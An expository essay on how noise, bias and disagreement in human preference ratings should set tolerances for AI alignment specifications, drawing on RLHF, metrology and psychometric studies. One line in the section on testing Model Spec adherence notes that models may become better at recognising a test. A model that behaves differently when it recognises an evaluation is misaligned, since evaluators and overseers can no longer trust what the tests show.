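# How uncertainty in measured human values should set tolerances for alignment specifications

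## What is measured and what a tolerance limits

An alignment specification is a statement of how an AI system should behave. Developers base specifications partly on data about what people want, and these data are noisy because samples are small, people change their answers, and raters disagree. A developer may want a system to match or respect some quantity about people's values, here called the value target, but know that quantity only roughly. The developer therefore also has to specify how far the system may deviate from the value target. Engineers call the permitted range a tolerance and have long-standing rules for working with one when measurements are uncertain. Those rules were not made for human values, so applying them here takes some care.

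### From ratings to a written specification

Preference data are ratings or choices in which people say which system behaviour they prefer or accept. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks one response as better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each record of such a comparison as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Datasets may also contain rankings of several responses or scores on a numerical scale. These labels are not ground truth in the way the answer to a sum is, because people judge under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may differ.

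Developers use the data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects preference data and uses them to train a separate reward model that scores each response by how much people would like it. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI-generated judgments have replaced some of the human ones, though leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

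Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If response A has reward r(A) and response B has reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

A reward model predicts which of two responses people would choose. If the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability of choosing either response is 50%, and if one reward is higher by one unit, the probability of choosing that response is about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The reward does not measure how much caution, or how much of any other quality, people want. A specification that sets a level for such a quality needs a scale on which that level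 has a meaning.

The specification is usually a long document in ordinary language. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026. Anthropic has a comparable constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec combines hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, with defaults, which they can. The Model Spec describes a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the company's models already do. Models fall short of this target partly because training lags behind revisions and cannot cover every situation that arises in use.

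Preference data are one input to such a document. In the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four candidate responses per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model that OpenAI had instructed to apply its Model Spec. OpenAI amended the Model Spec in response to some of the disagreements, after an internal review that also considered safety policy and practical limits. It acknowledges that the sample was small relative to the world's population and that requiring participants to read English introduced selection bias. It published confidence intervals for the agreement on each section of the Model Spec, but did not publish a permitted range of behaviour based on them.

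### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to specify how cautious an assistant should be when answering borderline medical questions, such as whether a person may combine two common painkillers. The scale runs from 0, where the assistant answers directly without a warning, to 100, where it declines to answer and refers the user to a doctor. The developer asks a random sample of 100 users what level they want. Their answers average 60, with a standard deviation of 20.

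The value target is the average level that the whole population of users would want, and 60 is an estimate of it. This definition still leaves open whether "caution" means more warnings, vaguer wording or more refusals. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, give the standard example from metrology, the science of measurement. The length of a metal bar is not fully defined until someone states the temperature, because the bar expands with heat. People also use numerical scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 75. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, reports such differences for scores from 0 to 100.

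### Four kinds of error

The classical model of measurement is a single line:

observed rating = true value + error.

Bokulich and Parker describe the traditional division of measurement error into random and systematic parts. The random part varies unpredictably between repetitions and would cancel out over endless repetitions. The systematic part stays constant or varies predictably, and repetition does not remove it. For ratings of values, it helps to distinguish four kinds of error, which can overlap in the data but need different remedies.

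Sampling error arises because the developer asks only some people. A second random sample of 100 users might average 58 or 63 even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Test-retest unreliability is inconsistency within one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, who rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The exchange was a user's "Hello" and the assistant's routine greeting.

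Rater disagreement is a difference between people's judgments of the same item, whatever its cause. On the painkiller question, one user may want a caution level of 40 and another 80, and each may repeat their answer next month. Neither is obviously in error. They may want different things or may have understood "caution" differently, and the classical model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

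Bias pushes the answers in one direction. If the questionnaire opens with a story about a patient harmed by bad advice, most users will probably ask for more caution than they otherwise would. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data, including a preference for long responses, flattery, and strong openings.

Averaging over more people deals with the first of these. For a random sample of n people whose answers have a standard deviation s, the standard error of the mean is

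standard error = s / √n.

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation it would show if the developer repeated the survey many times with fresh samples. In the example it is 20 / √100, or 2 points. If sampling is the only source of error, this is the standard uncertainty (u) of the estimated target. Surveying more users reduces u, including the part caused by random inconsistency within people, because that inconsistency is already included in the spread s. Surveying more users does not reduce their disagreement. With 10,000 users, the standard deviation of the answers would still be about 20, but the average would be known more precisely.

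Bias does not shrink either. Suppose the opening story adds 5 points to the average answer. The last column combines the two errors as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Users surveyed | Standard error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.0 |

Beyond about a hundred users, the developer would do better to rewrite the questionnaire than to recruit more people. With fewer users, recruitment still matters, and real datasets can have few raters for each item. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of what a good response should do or avoid from an average of about 17 participants per prompt, which would give a standard error of nearly 5 points in the medical example. When participants added their own criteria, only the person who wrote a criterion rated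 it.

Inconsistent answers may not scatter evenly around the right one. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and divided the annotators at the median level of inconsistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.19 points higher on average. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The gap does not show which half is nearer the truth, and part of it could be a real difference in outlook. But noise that pushes ratings in one direction would not cancel out in a larger panel with the same mix of people.

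The standard error does not reflect any of this. A small stated uncertainty does not guarantee a small error, because the people who calculated it may have overlooked a systematic effect (the main international guide to measurement uncertainty, quoted by Bokulich and Parker).

### The value target and the system's behaviour

The value target is uncertain, and so is the system's behaviour, because a tester sees a limited number of responses and has to choose how to score them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs, from verification, which checks whether the system meets the specification. Errors in the survey mostly threaten validation, while errors in the test mostly threaten verification.

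OpenAI estimates how well its models follow the Model Spec using 596 prompts that cover its text-only parts, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Another AI model scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts are not a random sample of ordinary use. If they were, a rate of 87% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur. Tests can also be biased. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* mentions very long conversations, which an evaluation may leave out, and models that become better at recognising a test. Guo and Wolfe set a pass mark for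 each response, but they state no range within which a model's true behaviour must lie.

Metrology has terms for that missing piece. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), reproduces JCGM 106:2012, a document by a joint committee of international measurement bodies. The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. The tolerance is a range of permissible true values, with full width T. For example, a grocery scale may have to show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams under a standard one-kilogram weight, which makes T one gram. The acceptance interval is a range of permissible measured values. Whether the scale conforms depends on the true value, but the inspector has only the measured value and so may leave a gap, called a guard band, between the tolerance limits and the acceptance limits.

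Applying these terms to an AI specification is a new use of them and not established practice. The natural measurand is the difference between the system's true behaviour and the value target:

difference = true behaviour − value target.

Suppose that the medical specification permits a difference of up to 10 points either way, so that T is 20. The survey estimate of the value target is 60 and the assistant's average caution, as tested, is 66, so the measured difference of 6 is within the limit. But if the survey estimate is 3 points too high and the test result is 2 points too low, users really want 57 and the assistant's true level is 68. The true difference is then 11, and the assistant violates its specification.

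The guide covers a simpler case, in which the tolerance limits are fixed constants. A developer could imitate it by writing "between 50 and 70" into the specification without mentioning the survey. Testing would then be easier, because only the assistant's behaviour would be uncertain. But the choice of 50 and 70 would still depend on the uncertain 60, and no test of the assistant could reveal that uncertainty. The guide also assumes that the tester is measuring a single property with an essentially unique true value and has corrected for every recognised significant systematic effect. Both assumptions are easier to defend for a kilogram weight than for opinions about medical advice.

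OIML calls the choices of tolerance limits and acceptance limits "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of departing from the intended quality, and it gives no formula for making them. A statistician can calculate how often a given pair of limits would let a bad system through, but whoever is responsible for the assistant has to decide how much unwanted or missing caution a patient should have to put up with.

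### Methods from separate fields

The methods for all this exist, but in separate fields. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, deals with inconsistent answers and disagreeing raters. Errors-in-variables statistics corrects models that someone has fitted to noisy inputs, and metrology deals with conformity to a tolerance. No accepted AI standard joins them. Song and colleagues, who drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, concluded that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Anyone who uses the borrowed methods on an AI specification has to justify each application. A reasonable order of work is:

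1. Decide whether disagreement between raters is error or part of the value target.
2. Check whether people give the same answer twice.
3. Separate the sources of error, by estimating what statisticians call variance components, and plan the survey accordingly.
4. Correct what a model learns from the ratings for the noise in them.
5. Set the width of the tolerance.
6. Find the highest agreement with human ratings that the data allow any system to reach.
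7. Test whether the system stays within the tolerance, with due allowance for measurement error.
8. Give up or redefine a target that is too noisy to specify or verify.

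## Decide whether disagreement is error or part of the target

If one user wants a caution level of 40 and another wants 80, the value target determines whether that gap is noise. The specifier has to choose the target before any statistical method can help.

### Five possible targets

The target can be the average of what people want, the majority's choice, the whole distribution of views, a limit that few people want crossed, or what each user wants. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect the variety of people's values, and distributional alignment aims to make a system's answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

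| Value target | How differences between people count |
|---|---|
| Population average | They make the estimate less certain but are not part of the target |
| Majority's choice | They decide which side wins, and the minority's view then drops out |
| Whole distribution | They are the target |
| Limit that few want crossed | The views at one end of the range set the target |
| Each user's own wish | They are the target, and one user's answer is a poor guide to another's |

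Careless answers are errors whatever the target is. Random errors largely cancel out in an average, but they widen a distribution, so people appear to disagree more than they do.

The targets can be far apart, as in the medical example, with its illustrative average of 60 and standard deviation of 20. Suppose that the answers follow a bell curve, that each answer is the least caution a user would accept, and that the developer wants a level that 90% of users accept. That level is about 86. With 100 users surveyed, its standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 2 for the average. If random inconsistency produced a quarter of the variance, the true standard deviation would be about 17 and the right level about 82, so a developer who ignored the inconsistency would make the assistant too cautious.

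The survey helps little in setting a personal target, however many people it covers, because only about 38% of users want a level within 10 points of 60.

### When 60% prefer one answer

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer responses with careful caveats. Under a majority target, the assistant always gives the direct response. Under a distributional target, it gives the direct response about 60% of the time. Under a personal target, it has to find out which the user prefers, by asking or from earlier conversations.

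If the assistant cannot find out which answer a user prefers, always giving A satisfies 60% of users. Giving A at random 60% of the time matches the user's preference in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of conversations, but people who like caveats get them 40% of the time instead of never.

A distributional target makes more sense when the system's job is to describe or predict opinion. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to state the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population would prefer one response to another. On the 60–40 question, a judge certain of A has an average squared error of 0.40, while one that gives A a probability of 60% has an error of 0.24. The training labels came from an AI model that adopted randomly chosen personas, so the method still needs to be tested on a distribution of real people's views.

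The 60% is itself an estimate. If m raters choose between two answers and a share p of them choose A, then

standard error of the share = √(p(1 − p) / m).

| Raters | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 400 | 2.4 | 55% to 65% |

With 50 raters, the range includes 50%, so the data do not establish that a majority prefers A. Even if the true share is 60%, about one in ten such surveys would produce a tie or a majority for B. With only three raters, a majority would prefer B 35% of the time. Sampling error matters most for a majority target, because a small change in the estimate can reverse the assistant's behaviour. Under a distributional target, an error of 7 points in the share changes how often the assistant chooses A by 7 points.

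Forcing people to choose also hides how many of them would have accepted either answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged them all. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two participants, but a majority target would have kept only one. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern for about 80% of prompts. The study is good evidence that people are often content with several answers, but three raters are too few to establish which ones. A developer setting a limit should ask what people would accept as well as what they prefer.

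### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement arises because people have different values. For example, one user would rather risk a mistake than sit through warnings, and another would not. Some arises because people read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question does not measure the same thing in the same way for everyone. The item itself can also be ambiguous. Chua and colleagues cite Malaysia's year of independence, which is 1957 if the question means Malaya and 1963 if it means the larger federation. Finally, raters can be careless. One annotator in the PRISM dataset gave a score of 47 on one occasion and 1 on another to a response that merely repeated the prompt.

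How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Differences in values may belong in the target, but different readings of the questions require a better questionnaire, ambiguous items need more detail, and careless answers should carry little or no weight.

Attention checks and repeated questions catch much of the carelessness. Ambiguity tends to make all sorts of raters disagree about particular items, and that disagreement should shrink when the developer adds the missing detail, such as the painkillers' doses. Different readings are harder to detect, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer twice and pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for them with interviews, comparisons of how answers cluster in different groups, and analysis of differential item functioning.

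Differential item functioning occurs when people from two groups answer an item differently even though they stand at the same level on whatever the questionnaire measures. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods for detecting it. In the simplest ones, the analyst gives each person a score based on the other items, and then compares the groups' answers to the suspect item among people with similar scores. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines these comparisons into one odds ratio. Logistic regression fits

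log odds of agreeing = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × (score × group).

The gap between the groups is b₂ at every score if b₃ is zero, and otherwise it changes with the score.

Applying this to preference data for an AI specification would be new. The developer might ask two groups of users four concrete questions, such as whether the assistant should state the maximum dose, and then ask whether it should "be cautious". If users who agree on the concrete questions still disagree on whether it should "be cautious", they may be interpreting "cautious" differently.

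The comparison works only if both groups understand the concrete questions in the same way. Items that the analyst trusts to meet this condition are called anchors, and a bad anchor can reverse the result. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, on which the true gaps between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. An analyst who wrongly uses the fifth item as the anchor finds gaps of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and overestimates one group's average on the underlying trait by 0.8. Both versions fit the answers equally well, so an analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether two groups want different things or read the questions differently, and has to justify an assumption about the items.

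Survey researchers face this problem in practice. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) compares Black and White respondents in four American datasets from 2008 and 2016. The items were related to the underlying attitude in broadly the same way in both groups, but the groups differed in the level of the attitude at which people moved from one answer to the next. Simply comparing average scores would mix that difference with any real difference in attitudes. The same doubt applies to ratings of AI. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues found that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Participants had received a definition of toxicity, but the regression cannot show whether men object less to toxic text or whether text has to be more extreme before they call it toxic.

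### Separating carelessness from group disagreement

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical model that tries to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups of annotators. Older models of this type assume that each item has one correct label and treat every departure from it as a mistake. NUTMEG allows one correct label for each group. It assumes that annotators either give their group's label or answer without regard to the item, and it estimates how often each annotator ignores the item. An annotator who disagrees with the majority therefore keeps a good score if their group shares the disagreement, but not if they disagree at random.

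In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes each item has one correct label. Recovering a minority's view takes many more labels per item when the minority is small. Five labels per item were enough to recover it with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%.

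On real data, training a classifier on NUTMEG's labels improved its predictions of how different groups rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness, where Ivey and colleagues suspect that opinions did not vary systematically by group. NUTMEG also treats sincere disagreement within a group as carelessness. If one group interprets "polite" differently, NUTMEG gives that group its own correct label, so a developer would still need to check for different interpretations.

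### Psychiatrists who disagreed

Experts might disagree less, since they share training and professional standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented mental health prompts. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

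Agreement among the three psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single rater, below the usual threshold of 0.40 for "fair" agreement. Averaging the three raters' scores raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556. The psychiatrists differed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over those about ADHD.

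Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", where Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was −0.203. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In interviews, Expert C said that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

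Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold incompatible but reasonable views about what an AI should do, and that an average of 3 would represent neither view. The interviews support this, but the two experts may also have understood "boundaries" differently. Splitting the question would help to test this. Raters could first say whether the response identifies itself as an AI, which is close to a matter of fact, and then whether it ought to. If they agreed on the first question but not the second, the dispute would clearly be about values.

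The correlation could also be low because the responses differed little. If nearly all of them handled disclaimers in a similar way, even modest disagreement among raters would produce a low correlation. The study also had only three raters, who rated each response once, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement came from inconsistency within each expert. The study is still enough to show that professional training does not guarantee a shared target.

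### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali and colleagues tested whether disagreement among raters is useful in training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts related to gender, and collected 27,375 ratings on five qualities. Each response had about three raters, who disagreed in 85% of cases. They then used the toxicity ratings to fine-tune seven language models, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the toxicity of the fine-tuned models' responses.

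| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did about as well, and an average contains no record of who disagreed. Majority voting may have done worse simply because it discards how strongly people felt. The poor result for full agreement is also unsurprising, since that rule discards most of the data. The experiment also measured toxicity rather than how closely the results matched the range of people's views. It is a good reason to avoid majority voting on graded scales, but a weaker reason to choose a distributional target.

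Most reward models cannot represent disagreement even when the data contain it. If 60% of raters prefer A, a Bradley–Terry model that learns from this share gives A a reward about 0.4 units higher than B. It would do the same if every rater had a slight, wavering preference for A. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, so that

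P(A preferred to B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices between pairs are not enough to determine these numbers, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The remedy again involves anchors, though here they are labels that record whether each response reaches a low and a high standard of quality. Two such thresholds give two equations for the two unknowns.

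With the anchors, accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1% for one dataset, although accuracy on a second test fell slightly. Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from other AI models, but a developer who wants s to describe disagreement between people should collect at least some of those labels from people.

### Whether to keep disagreement or combine it

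Researchers known as perspectivists argue that disagreement should be preserved in the dataset and the finished system. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat preserving human variation as an end in itself. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, with pure annotation error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Gârbacea adds that the errors from averaging accumulate, so a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a system that is wrong on all three.

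Many situations allow only one decision, but disagreement can still be recorded. Xu and colleagues give the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. A specification could likewise set one rule and record how many people objected and why. They also suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a system built for it.

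One reason to aggregate judgments is that individual labels contain errors. In Ivey and colleagues' politeness experiment, classifiers trained on every individual label did worse than those trained on NUTMEG's cleaned labels, and even majority voting often helped. But this only supports removing errors, which NUTMEG did while keeping the groups separate. Accountability is a stronger reason to aggregate. If an assistant behaves differently for every user, auditors have no common standard to test it against, and a system that knows each user's wishes can also manipulate them more easily.

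Gârbacea proposes personalising within bounds. Tone, length and level of detail can follow the user, while factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone, and users can inspect and correct what the system has learned about them. This seems right for clear cases, but people can still disagree about what should stay fixed. The psychiatrists could not agree on whether reminding users that they are talking to an AI is essential for safety, and no survey method will settle that for the developer. Personalisation also assumes that users' wishes are stable, which developers can test by repeating questions.

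One specification can use different targets for different behaviours. In the medical example, the developer could require a warning about dangerous drug combinations for everyone, set the general level of caution by the average of 60, and let each user choose how much explanation to receive. Differences in how much caution users want would then add to the uncertainty of the average, but the assistant would use differences in how much explanation they want to decide how much to tell each user.

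## Check whether people give the same answer twice

A single survey can show that a user wanted a caution level of 40 on Monday, but not whether the same user would say 40 again a week later. Inconsistent answers matter little if the value target is a population average, but much more if it is a distribution, a limit or each user's own wish. Psychologists check for inconsistency by asking the same people the same questions on two occasions, and they call the agreement between the answers test-retest reliability. This check is not yet routine in AI, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets contain too few repeated items to allow it.

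### How to run the check

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, drawn at random within each type of content. At least 20 other items should separate an item from its repeat, and the repeat should fall in a different session if possible. An annotator needs 15 to 20 repeats for a usable individual score. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The developer should include contested items among the repeats and report those separately, because people are very consistent on easy ones.

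The interval between the two rounds has to be long enough for people to forget their answers and short enough that few will have changed their minds. Researchers have mostly used between a day and two weeks. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, waited six to eight days and changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. The order of the items and the position of the options should also change. Otherwise a habit of choosing the left-hand option will look like a stable preference.

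Some repeats should reword the question without changing its meaning. Adding "and complete" to "Is this response accurate?", for example, makes it a different question. In a meta-analysis of 109 articles, McDonald (2021) found that positive or negative wording shifted moral judgments by 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correction for publication bias. On the medical survey, with its illustrative standard deviation of 20, the smaller effect would be about 4 points, or twice the standard error. Even the choice between instructions that people consider equivalent can affect answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement from 0.81 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

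The same people should see both wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing separate groups cannot accurately show how large framing effects are. For example, the two groups' averages would match if the new wording made half the people more cautious and the other half equally less cautious.

### What to report

For ratings on a scale, the usual statistic is the correlation r between the first and second answers. It is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares. If every user asks for 10 points more the second time, r is still 1, so the developer should also report the change in the average. For choices between two options, the simplest statistic is the share of answers that changed.

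The within-person standard deviation puts the inconsistency in the units of the scale:

within-person standard deviation = √(Σd² / 2n),

where d is the difference between one person's two answers, after subtracting any change in the average, and n is the number of people. The 2 is there because both answers contain error. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of how people evaluate translations, instead reports the average absolute difference between an annotator's two scores, which is easier to explain.

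Suppose that the 100 users in the medical example answer again after two weeks and that the within-person standard deviation is 10. Inconsistency then makes up a quarter of the total variance (10² out of 20²), and r is about 0.75. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 29% of users will give two answers more than 15 points apart. A single answer gives a user's own level to within about 20 points either way, and averaging four answers would halve that margin. The 95% range for r would be 0.65 to 0.82 with 100 users and 0.53 to 0.87 with 30.

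### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Each person had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, dependants and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The researchers expected almost everyone to choose the same patient in three of these pairs, and expected people to disagree about the other three.

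The results come from the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 responses. The researchers also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check, for example by giving the kidney to someone whose life it would shorten by a decade. They defined stability as the share of a participant's answers to a pair that matched their more frequent choice, so it cannot fall below 50%.

| Repeated pair in Study Two | Choices for the more popular patient | Average stability |
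|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial, first | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial, second | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial, third | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial, first | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial, second | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial, third | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In Study One, stability on the pairs meant to be controversial was 90–95%, but only one of those pairs really divided the participants. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, some people always gave the same answer and others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

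A stability of 86% indicates less consistency than it seems to. Someone who chooses one patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24% of the time. Allowing for the spread between participants lowers the average to about 20%. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59%, because the measure counts whichever answer comes up more often. A developer should therefore not compare this measure directly with the share of changed answers in a study with two occasions.

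To look for causes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices. This estimated how much weight the person gave each feature, which the researchers used to calculate how close the two patients in a pair were in that person's view. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the patients were closer (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap between patients). The number of features that differed explained little. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and still reached 99% stability.

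Haste does not seem to be the main cause either. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6), and excluding quick answers did not raise average stability. This evidence is correlational and comes from small samples, but it suggests that people change their answers mostly when they find the choice close. That is awkward for a developer, who learns most about where a person draws the line from close choices.

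The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs. Models of an invented participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%, so more than half of the disagreement could come from fitting a model to so few choices. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. However, the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which probably made those models more accurate and the gap too small.

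### Sacrificial dilemmas in three waves

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person's death would save five. Participants rated whether the character should act, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), in three waves about a week apart.

| | First to second wave | Second to third wave |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 288 | 241 |
| Average correlation (range across dilemmas) | 0.66 (0.55–0.74) | 0.74 (0.65–0.85) |
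| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint (range) | 14% (8–20%) | 12% (6–17%) |

Between the first two waves, the reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were not small movements around the middle. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one judgment, but only about 5% reversed three or more, so removing a few unreliable people would not have solved the problem.

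Two of the dilemmas show why one statistic is not enough. For "Transplant", 30% of ratings changed and the correlation was 0.61. For "Footbridge", 48% changed, yet the correlation was higher, at 0.72. This is probably because people agreed more about "Transplant". When most people give nearly the same answer, a few large changes are enough to lower the correlation.

The one direct test on chatbot responses is no more reassuring than the kidney and trolley studies, which covered very different choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses to their own queries, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With only ten people, these figures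 are very rough. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" pairs, which gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls.

### Inconsistency in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, although neither dataset was designed for this. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

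| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates include differences that may be reasonable, because similar prompts are not identical. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues consider one prompt more harmful than the other, so an annotator who correctly scored it 20 points higher still counts as inconsistent. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 flagged pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. A robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs produced a rate of 54.9%, which probably also includes reasonable differences.

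The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 12.5% of the scores differed by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. The medical example, with its within-person standard deviation of 10, would produce the same total of 29%, but only about 3% of its users would give answers more than 30 points apart. Small variation around a fixed view would not produce so many large differences. They suggest that many annotators misread one version or thought about it differently.

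The largest jump came from one annotator, who gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. It is debatable whether even these requests are equivalent, since one mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", and their average ratings were 80 and 65.

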